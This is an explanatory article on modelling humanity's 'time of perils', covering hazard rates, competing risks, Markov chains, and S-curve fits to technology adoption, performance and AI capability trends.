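# S-curve models of technological advance and the chance per year of leaving a time of perils

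## What is a time of perils, and what is a rate of leaving it?

A time of perils is a period in which a civilisation can wreck or destroy itself and has not yet reached lasting safety. The period can end in extinction, in a collapse to older technology, or in escape to a safer condition, such as several self-sustaining settlements on different worlds. In one family of models, each ending has a chance per year, and these chances determine which ending is likely to come first. In S-curve models, the yearly chances start near zero, climb as the relevant technologies mature, and then level off.

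The phrase "time of perils" comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined the same story on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover science and soon hold enormous powers. Some civilisations limit what they may do and survive, while others perish. Sagan thought the present special because technology has for the first time given a species the means to wipe itself out, and has also given it the means to settle other worlds, so that a disaster on one would probably leave the rest untouched. He did not claim to know whether the new weapons would hasten extinction more than spaceflight would delay it. The models are attempts to put numbers on roughly that question.

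The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. MacAskill (2022) collects the passages in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*. In 1984 Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote that humanity, if it acts wisely, will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period". The philosopher Toby Ord calls the period "the precipice" and dates it from the first atomic explosion. In a 2019 talk, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at roughly one in six over the coming century. Humanity would be unlikely to avoid catastrophe for many centuries at that level of risk, so Ord expects the period to be short, ending when humanity either reduces the risk or suffers such a catastrophe.

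### The time of perils hypothesis

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* distinguishes "existential risk pessimism", the claim that risk is high now, from "the time of perils hypothesis", the claim that risk will stay high for some centuries and then fall to a low level and stay there if humanity gets through. Someone can accept the first claim without the second. As MacAskill points out, risk could also stay high indefinitely, in which case we should not expect a very long future. The topic page *Time of perils* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses "hypothesis" for the bare claim that we live in a time of perils. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, include a permanent and substantial fall in risk in the definition, and models of escape require this stronger sense.

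The expected length of humanity's future depends heavily on the second claim, that the risk will drop. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries on average. At 0.1%, it could expect nearly a thousand. Thorstad models the perils as a fixed number of centuries at the high risk, followed by the low one. Humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries at 20% and about a 33% chance of surviving five, but it could expect a long future after that only if the risk dropped. Thorstad doubts that the drop will happen, and bases a criticism of the case for reducing existential risk on that doubt.

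The EA Forum page quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on why risk might fall. His reasons include cheap detection and sterilisation against pathogens, local production that can regrow after a disruption, settlements in space, and AI systems that do what their makers intend and can block those that do not. Jebari and Adler argue from theories of international relations that humanity, if it survives, will probably come under some world system of governance, and that this would reduce the risk.

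Bernard (2023) is more doubtful. In *Charting the precipice*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bernard broke a strong version of the view, in which well-aligned AI ends the danger and a vast and valuable future follows, into 18 premises. Many of them may have to be true at once, so Bernard thought it reasonable to give the whole view a low probability. But some of the premises are about ethics or how good the future would be, so that low probability does not apply to the fall in risk alone. Shulman's list is structured differently because its items help one another and no single one must succeed. Yet most of them deal with only some of the dangers, so one success would probably not be enough.

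### States and the moves between them

A model of escape needs a list of the states a civilisation can be in, including a safe one, and the chance of each move between them. We can build one without settling this dispute. The list below follows *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023). Arepo is the pseudonym of an EA Forum writer who later published a calculator based on these states.

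- Preindustrial: technology from before the first industrial revolution, or its equivalent in a later civilisation.
- Industrial: technology comparable to that of the first industrial revolution, but no means of doing enough damage to throw civilisation back to an earlier state.
- Time of perils: the means to do such damage, for instance with nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics, but not yet several isolated and self-sustaining settlements. Arepo counts the current one from 1945.
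- Multiplanetary: at least two self-sustaining settlements, advanced enough to found new ones if the others vanished, and far enough apart that some kinds of catastrophe would not reach them all. Despite the name, an extremely well-kept bunker system could qualify.
- Interstellar or secure: self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems, or lasting security of some other kind.
- Extinct: the end of whatever kind of life one values, at any time before the death of the Sun.

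A move from the time of perils to either of the safer states, multiplanetary or interstellar, is called an escape. A fall to industrial or preindustrial technology is called a collapse, and a civilisation that recovers from one will enter another time of perils, called a rerun. Escape to the multiplanetary state is not final, and considerable danger remains. In *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo gives an early estimate, with a warning not to take it too seriously, that the chance of eventually becoming interstellar is 52% from the present time of perils and 78% from the multiplanetary state.

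A Markov chain is a table of the chances of moving between such states in one step, which here is one year. The table below has only three states, and its numbers are illustrative.

| This year | Next year: time of perils | Next year: extinct | Next year: secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of perils | 98.7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Extinct | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Secure | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Every row adds up to 100%. The extinct and secure states are "absorbing", meaning that a civilisation that enters one never leaves it. Applying the table repeatedly gives the chances for later years. After two years, the chance of still being in the time of perils is 98.7% of 98.7%, or about 97.4%. The chance of extinction by then is 0.3% from the first year plus 0.3% of the 98.7% that remained, or just under 0.6%.

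In the table, next year's chances depend only on the civilisation's present state, not on how it got there. Ismam, in *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov chains*, applies methods from insurance to Ord's estimates and thinks this assumption is harmless because no existential risk seems to depend much on the past. Where the past does matter, a modeller can include it in the definition of the state. Arepo gives the current time of perils and later ones separate rows, since a civilisation in a later one would start with hardly any fossil fuels but could learn from a past cataclysm.

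### Hazard and cumulative hazard

Each yearly chance in the first row is a hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in a year, given that it has not happened yet. The condition matters because a civilisation that died out in year 10 faces no danger in year 50. Cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the yearly hazards over a period, or the area under the hazard curve if the hazard varies smoothly. Rodríguez, in the Princeton lecture notes *Survival Models*, suggests thinking of it as the sum of the risks faced over the period.

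H is not itself a probability, and over a long enough period it can exceed 1. To turn it into one, divide a year with hazard h into n short slices, each with a chance h/n of the event. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − h/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices shrink this approaches e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. Getting through several years means multiplying such terms together, which adds up their exponents. So:

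chance of no event = e^(−H)

chance of the event = 1 − e^(−H)

With a hazard of 0.2% a year for 100 years, H is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. The chance of avoiding the event is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, so the chance of the event is about 18%. Adding the yearly chances would give 20%, which is too high because the danger in later years counts only if the earlier years have passed safely.

The formula is exact when the hazard acts continuously. Stanford University's *Survival analysis* notes that it is an approximation for a chance taken once a year. The error is negligible at these sizes, since subtracting 0.998¹⁰⁰ from 1 also gives 18%, but it starts to matter when the yearly chances are large. Ten years at 20% a year give 86% by the formula and 89% by direct multiplication. Replacing each yearly chance p with −ln(1 − p) before adding makes the formula exact for yearly chances too.

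The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the cumulative hazard from a probability of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, converts a 75% probability of catastrophe over a period into a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39. The same calculation converts Ord's one in six per century into a cumulative hazard of 0.18, or a steady 0.18% a year, close to the example above.

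A reader of Ismam's post objected that this conversion overstates the later risk, because it compounds Ord's figure as if it were a known rate, when the figure already includes uncertainty about the true rate. For example, suppose the true risk per century is equally likely to be zero or one in three. The risk in the first century is then one in six. Surviving that century is some evidence for the safer case, so the risk in the second century drops to about 13%.

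Cumulative hazard also gives "low and stays low" a precise meaning. An event is certain to happen eventually only if H grows without limit, as it does under any constant hazard, however small. *What is existential security?* reproduces an example from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which H stays bounded. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity lasts 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead shrinks by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks sum to only 10% over unlimited time, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is just over 90%.

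### Competing hazards

In a time of perils harm and escape are both possible every year, and whichever comes first ends the period. Let r be a constant hazard of harm and s a constant hazard of escape. The period ends in a given year with a chance of r + s, and if it ends, the chance that escape ended it is s/(s + r). Since this share is the same in every year, it is also the chance over the whole period:

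chance of escaping first = s/(s + r)

With r = 0.3% and s = 1%, as in the table, the chance of escape is 1/1.3, or about 77%. This chance depends only on the ratio of r to s. If both hazards were ten times smaller, it would still be 77%, but the average wait would grow from about 77 years to about 770. (The two 77s match only because s is 1%.) Halving r to 0.15% raises the chance of escape to 87%.

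Each hazard also lowers the chance of the other event. On its own, a harm with a hazard of 0.3% a year has a 26% chance of striking within a century. When escape is also possible, that chance falls to 17%, because in many cases the civilisation escapes first. By the end of the century, there is a 56% chance that it has escaped and a 27% chance that neither event has happened.

When hazards vary over time, their timing affects how likely each is to be the one that causes an existential catastrophe. Ismam gave nuclear war and climate change the same 0.1% chance of causing one within a century when considered alone. For illustration, Ismam let the nuclear hazard peak around 2050 and the climate hazard double every ten years. With all the other risks included, the chance fell to 0.095% for nuclear war and 0.088% for climate change, because the later a hazard arrives, the more likely it is that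 another has already caused a catastrophe. The gap is tiny because the competing risks are fairly small, but it would widen if they were large.

### Why constant rates are a poor picture

The formula s/(s + r) gives the same result whatever the date. Applied from 1945, the figures above give an implausibly high chance, about 9%, that humanity would have escaped by 1955, two years before the first artificial satellite. They also give the same 77% chance of eventual escape in 1945, today, and in any later year when humanity is still in the time of perils. Eighty years of work on rockets, vaccines or treaties would leave the prospects unchanged, and so would a depression or a war that undid ten years of that work.

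Constant hazards fit poorly with the reasons for speaking of a time of perils. On Sagan's account, advancing technology produces both the weapons and the way out, so both hazards should change as technology advances. Arepo started with a model that had roughly constant chances, then developed a version focused on the perils because the risk per year is "less of a constant than a function of technological and social progress". *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* applies the same reasoning to the shape of the curves. Technology enables most of the moves out of a time of perils, good and bad, so the yearly chance of each follows an S-curve or a diminishing-returns curve. The horizontal axis of such a curve is measured in progress years. A progress year is a level of technology, labelled by the years of uninterrupted advance needed to reach it from the start of the perils. Each progress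 year becomes a separate state, with its own row in the table and its own hazards of extinction, collapse and escape.

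## Why would technology advance along an S-curve, and does it?

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the standard equation for an S-curve in 1838 to describe human populations that grow until they run short of room. Later researchers applied it to epidemics, seeds, fuels and machines. Most of the good evidence that technology follows S-curves concerns how many people use it. There is much less evidence that technologies themselves improve along an S-curve, and it is hard to tell from an unfinished curve where it will level off.

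### The logistic equation

Let y be the size of whatever is growing, such as the number of farms that use a new seed. Suppose that its growth is proportional to y, because existing users bring in new ones, and also to the fraction of the room that is still empty. If L is the most that y can reach, that fraction is 1 − y/L, and

dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L)

where dy/dt is the growth per year and k is a constant. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, which is exponential growth. The yearly increase is largest when y is half of L, where it equals kL/4. After that, the loss of room outweighs the gain in users.

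The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio of y to the room left, y/(L − y). The top of this ratio grows at a rate of k(1 − y/L), while the bottom shrinks at a rate of ky/L. These two rates always add up to k, so the ratio grows exponentially from start to finish. If m is the date when the ratio equals 1, which is when y is half of L, then

y/(L − y) = e^(k(t − m))

and rearranging gives the logistic function:

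y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

A higher ceiling L stretches the curve upwards, a later midpoint m slides it to the right, and a higher steepness k shortens the climb. As y rises from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, the ratio y/(L − y) grows from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes (ln 81)/k years, or about 4.4/k. At k = 0.1 the climb takes about 44 years. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025), a study of power generation, recommends plotting this ratio on a logarithmic axis to look for logistic growth in data. On that axis the ratio follows a straight line throughout, whereas the share y/L bends as it nears the ceiling.

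A diminishing-returns curve follows from a simpler rule, in which growth depends only on the room left:

dy/dt = k(L − y), so y = L(1 − e^(−kt))

It rises fastest at the start. The table compares the two shapes when both have a ceiling of 100 and reach half of it in year 50.

| Year | S-curve (k = 0.1) | Diminishing-returns curve (k = 0.0139) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
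| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 92.4 | 64.6 |
| 100 | 99.3 | 75 |

In a model of a time of perils, the S-curve would keep the yearly chance of leaving almost unchanged for a few decades, then change it rapidly. With the other curve, that chance would already be substantial after ten years.

### Three reasons for an S-curve

The simplest reason is that people take up a technology after contact with someone who uses it. A farmer who plants a new seed shows the harvest to the neighbours, and some of them then plant the same seed. The number of meetings between users and non-users is proportional to the size of each group, so adoption follows the logistic rule, as does the spread of an infection through a population.

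In the classic study, *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic functions to the spread of hybrid seed corn in the United States, one for each state and each crop reporting district. His data were the percentages of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed, as Sutch explains in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*. Griliches could then describe the differences between areas with three numbers for each: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. The curves account for at least 98% of the variation in the data (R² values of 0.98 and above), according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, a summary of the paper.

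A close fit does not show that contact was the cause. In a later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches attributed the geographic differences to how profitable the seed was in each place. Differences in profit can produce an S-curve even if farmers don't copy each other. If a few farms gain a lot from a new seed, most gain a moderate amount and a few gain little, then a steady fall in its price will lead a few farms to adopt it, then many, then the last few. Griliches later noted that time in the logistic curve had been "essentially exogenous", meaning that the equation did not explain why adoption rose over time.

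The marketing scholar Frank Bass extended the contact model in 1969 by adding people who adopt a product without copying anyone:

dy/dt = (p + q y/L)(L − y)

Here p is the strength of independent adoption and q the strength of imitation. With p = 0 this is the logistic equation, and with q = 0 it is the diminishing-returns equation. These are the two extremes of one family of curves, and data can show where a given technology lies between them. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) did this for home solar panels. The best estimate of p was consistent with zero, so the Bass and logistic models described the growth since June 2016 equally well. The data showed both the slow start and the levelling-off. The fit was poorer early on, when there were fewer than 1,000 installations.

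Substitution can also produce a logistic curve. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry proposed that when a new product replaces an old one, such as detergent replacing soap, the ratio of the new product's share to the old one's grows exponentially. This is the ratio y/(L − y) again, with L equal to 100% of the market. With more than two competitors, the rule must be modified so that the shares still add up to 100%. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024) splits renewable energy other than hydropower into wind, solar and the rest, which had shares of 48%, 33% and 19% in 2022. It uses data from 2012 to 2020 to project the rise of solar and the decline of the rest as straight lines on a logistic scale, and gives wind the remaining share. Once wind starts to decline along its own line, solar gets the remainder instead. One of the three shares is therefore always calculated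 from the other two, and it need not follow a logistic curve.

Contact and substitution both concern how widely people use a technology. The third reason, an approach to a physical limit, concerns how well it works. An engine design has a maximum efficiency, and improvements get harder to find as engineers approach it. But a limit alone explains only the flattening and would give a diminishing-returns curve, so the slow start needs a separate explanation. The management consultant Richard Foster, who popularised the performance S-curve in 1986, attributed the slow start to learning, experiments and failures, which mean that early investment in a new technology produces few concrete improvements. Another possible explanation is that better versions of a technology help to pay for or build the next ones. If neither explanation applies, a modeller has no reason to prefer the S-curve.

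### Adoption follows the curve fairly well

Globally and over the long run, technology adoption often follows an S-curve. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues call this pattern well documented for historical technologies, but their country-level data on wind and solar power also show two departures from it.

A new technology's growth is erratic at first. High costs and frequent failures hold it back, and its early progress is a poor guide to its later growth. Jakhmola and colleagues dated "take-off" to the point when erratic growth becomes consistent. In the median country, onshore wind took off when it supplied 0.8% of electricity, and solar when it supplied 1%. They found that by 2023 wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90. But only successful technologies take off, so a collection of completed S-curves leaves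 out the failures. A modeller who assumes an S-curve for space settlement is also assuming that it will succeed.

The middle of the curve is also often longer and bumpier than in a logistic curve. Many countries had long periods of roughly steady growth, made up of several pulses. A change in subsidies or market rules could restart growth that seemed to be levelling off. Jakhmola and colleagues therefore also simulated countries with a "bilogistic" curve, which is the sum of two logistic curves.

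### Performance is much less regular

For a time of perils, performance matters at least as much as adoption. The danger from engineered pandemics depends partly on how many laboratories can make a pathogen (adoption) and partly on how bad the worst pathogen would be (performance). A self-sustaining settlement on another world requires far better rockets and life support than today's, and a second company with the same rockets would do little to bring it closer.

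An adoption curve has to flatten eventually because a share of a market cannot exceed 100%, but speed, cost and computing power have no such obvious limit. The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis found that performance tends to stand still for years and then jump. For example, gas-discharge lighting stagnated for so long that arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years, overtook it. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially and took the lead again. Someone fitting an S-curve during the long pause would have concluded that the technology was mature. Sood, Tellis and colleagues later built a forecasting model based on these waits and jumps, and it predicted performance better than the Bass model or the Gompertz curve, another S-curve.

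A smooth curve can still be useful for forecasting a technology that advances in irregular steps. If nobody knows when a breakthrough will come, but it is more likely to come near a certain year than far from it, then the expected level of performance rises along an S-curve even though the actual level will jump. The curve then describes the forecaster's uncertainty about when the jump will happen.

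Long exponential trends are harder to reconcile with S-curves. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines the two best-known forms. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, cost is a power of cumulative production, so it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes how Nagy, Farmer and co-authors tested both laws, along with one based on the scale of production, against price and production data for 62 technologies, mostly in energy, chemicals and information technology. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better, and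 the two laws' errors were mostly in the same direction and of similar size.

The laws are hard to tell apart because production has often grown exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt) and cost is proportional to x^(−b), then cost is proportional to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law. For example, if cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, b is 0.32. If cumulative production also grows by 30% a year, cost falls by about 8% a year.

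Neither law contains a ceiling on performance, but Wright's law predicts a slowdown if adoption follows an S-curve. Once sales level off, cumulative production grows by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Costs therefore fall by a smaller percentage each year. Costs can also have a floor. Coal plants have to buy coal, whose price has shown no lasting downward trend, so cheaper plants can reduce the cost of coal-fired electricity only so far.

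### Successive S-curves

Many S-curves in a row can look like steady growth. According to *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012), the usual view in engineering is that performance under one technological approach nears its natural limit, and then a new S-curve begins. For example, Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, reads the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stayed there. The ceiling is partly economic, because no government or company wanted to pay for anything faster.

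The overall trend depends on how the curves combine. If each new technology adds the same amount and they arrive at even intervals, the total rises in a roughly straight line. If each multiplies what came before, growth is closer to exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved a theorem about the second case, using the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Each curve multiplies the total at a steady rate before its midpoint and contributes almost no further growth well after it. With five curves, the growth rate starts at five times that of a single curve, falls to four times after the first midpoint, and so on down to zero after the last.

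The growth rate here falls throughout, although on a rough plot the growth could pass for exponential until near the end. The rate stays constant only if new curves keep starting. A long exponential trend is therefore some evidence that a field has kept finding new approaches, and extending the trend in a forecast means assuming that the field will find more.

So a single S-curve for all the technology that bears on escape levels off only if new approaches run out or would no longer raise the yearly chance of escape. The second seems more plausible to me than technology as a whole running out of new approaches, since a civilisation that could found settlements easily would gain little from better rockets.

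### AI benchmarks as a test

AI shows how a technology can level off on every individual measure while it continues to improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and no model can score above 100%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined whether 60 language-model benchmarks could still separate the five best models. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error expected from a limited number of questions. On 29 of the 60, the gap was small enough for them to rate saturation as high or very high. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, so part of the levelling-off came from the tests being too coarse. The top models can also bunch together at a low score, and a later advance may then separate them again.

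*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale, because each one covers only a narrow range of ability. Such indexes often treat the chance of a correct answer as a logistic function of a model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A benchmark score can then follow an S-curve even when ability rises in a straight line. For example, if ability rises by one unit a year, all questions are equally difficult and the steepness is 1, the score is 12% two years before the midpoint, 50% at the midpoint, 88% two years after it and 98% four years after it.

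The research organisation Epoch AI maintains such a combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this feature gained about 6 points a year. The record rose from 137 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162 in June 2026, with no sign of levelling off. The units are arbitrary, so a straight line on the index does not prove that underlying ability is growing linearly. But the index has kept rising while scores on the saturated benchmarks have levelled off, which counts against inferring a ceiling on the technology from a ceiling on a test.

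Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI progress, judging each curve by how well it predicted later data. Three of the measures showed acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the other. This is roughly what the start of a new S-curve would look like. The comparison cannot show whether the new curve will flatten, because none of the eight curves levels off. The three accelerating measures also mostly concern programming and mathematics.

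### Why an unfinished curve does not reveal its ceiling

An S-curve looks like an exponential until it is well under way. When t is far below m, the term e^(−k(t − m)) in the logistic function is much larger than 1, so

y ≈ L e^(k(t − m)) = (L e^(−km)) e^(kt)

Early data can therefore reveal the steepness k and the product L e^(−km), but not L and m separately. A ceiling ten times as high, with a midpoint ln(10)/k years later, gives the same product. The table shows two such curves, both with k = 0.1.

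| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint in year 50 | Ceiling 1,000, midpoint in year 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| 40 | 26.9 | 35.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 91 |
| 80 | 95 | 668 |

How early we can detect the ceiling depends on the noise in the data. The logistic curve falls below the pure exponential by a fraction of exactly y/L, its height as a fraction of the ceiling, so at 20% of its ceiling it is 20% below the exponential. If measurements are accurate only to within 10%, a single one can hardly reveal the ceiling until the curve reaches 10% of it. Many measurements together can reveal it somewhat earlier, provided that the growth is logistic.

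*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, by Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, measured the resulting errors by fitting some 35,000 curves to artificial data, generated from known logistic curves with added noise. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. This is reassuring for someone already past the midpoint, but it is a best case, since the simulated data came from a logistic curve. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) recalled the "blood and tears" of 22 years spent fitting between 15,000 and 20,000 such curves to real data.

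Work on solar power supports the rule. The study of home solar panels above put the ceiling only 6% higher than the 112,086 installations in place by May 2024. According to the study, this estimate can be trusted because growth had already peaked, and good estimates are feasible only after that point. World solar power has not reached its peak growth. Jakhmola and colleagues could detect a midpoint in the global growth of onshore wind but not of solar, and they found that estimates of the ceiling often shift substantially as new data arrive. Fits to early data tend to miss the coming slowdown and overshoot the ceiling, while fits made just after a first slowdown tend to miss the next pulse of growth and undershoot it.

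Past forecasts of solar power have been both too high and too low. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended the exponential trend and calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption in 2027, but cautioned that this was only an extrapolation. The central projection of Jakhmola and colleagues for 2030 is 12.3% of electricity, which is only part of energy consumption. The International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar, as *Beyond 2050* (2025) points out. *Beyond 2050* fits a logistic curve to past data combined with a published scenario for the future, so the curve's ceiling comes largely from the scenario.

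Jakhmola and colleagues tried to get around the problem by learning from countries that adopted early. They simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries at different stages, and trained a statistical model to infer the global path from incomplete national ones. Given data only up to 2015, the model projected that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity in 2023. The actual figure was 7%. We can't use a similar method for a time of perils, because we have no other civilisations further along the curve to learn from.

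A recent S-curve forecast for AI went wrong within months. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 196 days. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 15 models released up to November 2025 and found a midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, of 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been below five hours. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher whose median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours. The researcher warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the tests contain few very long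 tasks, but it seems unlikely that the true horizon was under five hours.

Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast. On the data they had, it fitted more closely than METR's exponential, although they noted that the comparison was unfair because the two fits minimised different kinds of error. A close fit to past data does not settle where the ceiling is. METR gives the same reason in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for not fitting logistic curves, saying that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

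Alexander concludes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. An engineer who knows what limits a ramjet can estimate its top speed without waiting for speed records to level off. Where nobody understands the process, Alexander suggests assuming that the trend will continue for about as long as it already has. This rule gives a rough date for the slowdown but leaves the ceiling very uncertain. If something has grown exponentially by a factor of 1,000, another period of the same length would multiply it by 1,000 again, while half that time would multiply it by only about 32.

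There is even less data to fit for escape from a time of perils. No one has founded a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth, so modellers have no past successes from which to estimate a ceiling and must choose one by judgement. The choice has little effect on estimates for the near future if the present level and steepness are about right, as the first rows of the table above show, but it has a large effect on estimates for the later decades, when most of the chance of escape is likely to fall.

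## How is an S-curve turned into a chance per year?

Arepo's full calculator is a Python program that fills in a table of moves between states, with a separate row for each progress year. Its published runs allow for up to 3,000 progress years in each time of perils. Nobody could choose that many yearly chances by hand, so a formula generates them from a few numbers for each way of leaving. The case for giving that formula the shape of an S-curve rests on three premises:

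1. Technology enables most of the ways of leaving a time of perils, both harmful and safe.
2. The capability behind each of them builds up as technology advances and then levels off.
3. The chance per year of leaving in a given way is proportional to that capability.

If all three hold, each hazard equals a fixed ceiling multiplied by the capability as a fraction of its maximum, so the hazard curve has the same shape as the capability curve.

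The first premise is easiest to accept for the harmful exits. *Extinction of the human species* notes that science in the last century produced both nuclear bombs and the means to coordinate their use on a large scale, and predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. Escape also depends on technology if it means settling other worlds, but the system of world governance that Jebari and Adler expect would depend more on politics than on space technology. The calculator allows a direct move from the time of perils to lasting security, but the default chance is zero, so anyone who expects treaties or AI to end the danger has to change it.

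The second premise is in some tension with the evidence for the first. If ever more devastating weapons keep arriving, destructive capability may never level off. The hazard still could, because weapons already certain to destroy civilisation if used cannot become more certain to do so. Arepo thinks of the curve as flattening when the world has built its full stock of the dangerous technologies we can currently foresee, and an unforeseen technology would need an additional curve.

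### Having a weapon and using it

The third premise is the weakest, because having a weapon does not determine the chance of using it. The hazard of collapse from war is roughly the chance per year that a major war breaks out multiplied by the chance that such a war would bring down civilisation. Technology strongly affects the second number but has much less effect on the first. Suppose that a major war has a 1% chance of starting each year, and that better weapons raise the chance of collapse in such a war from zero to 30%. The hazard then rises from zero to 0.3% a year. If relations between the great powers improve and the chance of war halves, the hazard falls to 0.15% a year with the same weapons.

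People who forecast wars pay more attention to politics than to weapons. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) asked four of its members for the chance of a third world war. Their answers ranged from 10% to 40%, with a geometric mean of 15%. In their comments, they based these figures on particular conflicts, mainly a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and in one case a war between Russia and NATO. One forecaster started with forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which gave each of those wars about a 10% chance. The forecaster then estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that such a war would kill at least ten million people, as a world war would. None of the comments mentioned any change in weapons technology.

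An S-curve can still be used despite this objection if the chance of war varies around a stable average. Its ceiling is then an average over tense and calm decades, which fits Arepo's description of the ceiling as an upper limit on the average yearly chance. But the average may not be stable. Mutual deterrence could make war less likely as weapons become more destructive, and the lower chance of war would then partly offset the greater destructiveness. Governments can also give up weapons. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has shrunk by about four fifths since the mid-1980s, even though the technology for building them has not got worse.

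The premise works better for engineered pandemics. If a small, fairly constant fraction of the people able to make a dangerous pathogen would release one, by accident or on purpose, the yearly chance of a release grows with the number of people able to make one. Cheaper equipment would raise that number until almost every laboratory had the equipment. An S-curve for adoption would therefore lead directly to an S-curve for the hazard.

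The ability to escape may also go unused. Astronauts last left the Moon in 1972, and nobody landed there in the following fifty years because no government wanted to pay for it. A civilisation could likewise be able to found a self-sustaining settlement long before anyone did. This would lower the ceiling of the escape curve without changing its shape, as long as willingness to pay did not depend much on the date.

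Another objection is that technology can also reduce danger. According to a comment on the EA Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a model by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner depends on the assumptions that research on safety technologies lowers risk exponentially and does so fast enough. In such a model, risk can fall while humanity is still confined to one planet. An S-curve for extinction can only rise or stay level, so better vaccines or early-warning systems can lower its ceiling or delay its rise but cannot make it fall. Under Arepo's default settings, humanity can permanently reduce the yearly danger only by becoming multiplanetary.

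Arepo acknowledges part of this problem in the first limitation listed for the model, which is that it covers only technological progress and whatever behaves like it. A lasting totalitarian world government, or unusually good or bad work on AI safety, could make the picture very different. Users can replace the function for any exit, for example with one that rises and then falls.

### Progress years

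The horizontal axis of each curve shows progress years instead of calendar years. Progress years are based on a constant ideal rate of advance, so a civilisation that has suffered global setbacks is in an earlier progress year than its calendar year.

In 2024, 79 years had passed since 1945, but Arepo put humanity in progress year 71, based on an informal look at world economic output, which stagnated or shrank in some of those years. Someone who thinks the space race could easily have continued might choose an earlier progress year, since spacecraft would be much better by now if it had.

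On a calendar axis, the hazards would rise with the date even if a depression or a war had stopped all technical progress. Using progress years avoids this and also lets the model represent a catastrophe that destroys 50 years of progress without causing a collapse. Arepo says such a catastrophe would be invisible in most discussions of existential risk.

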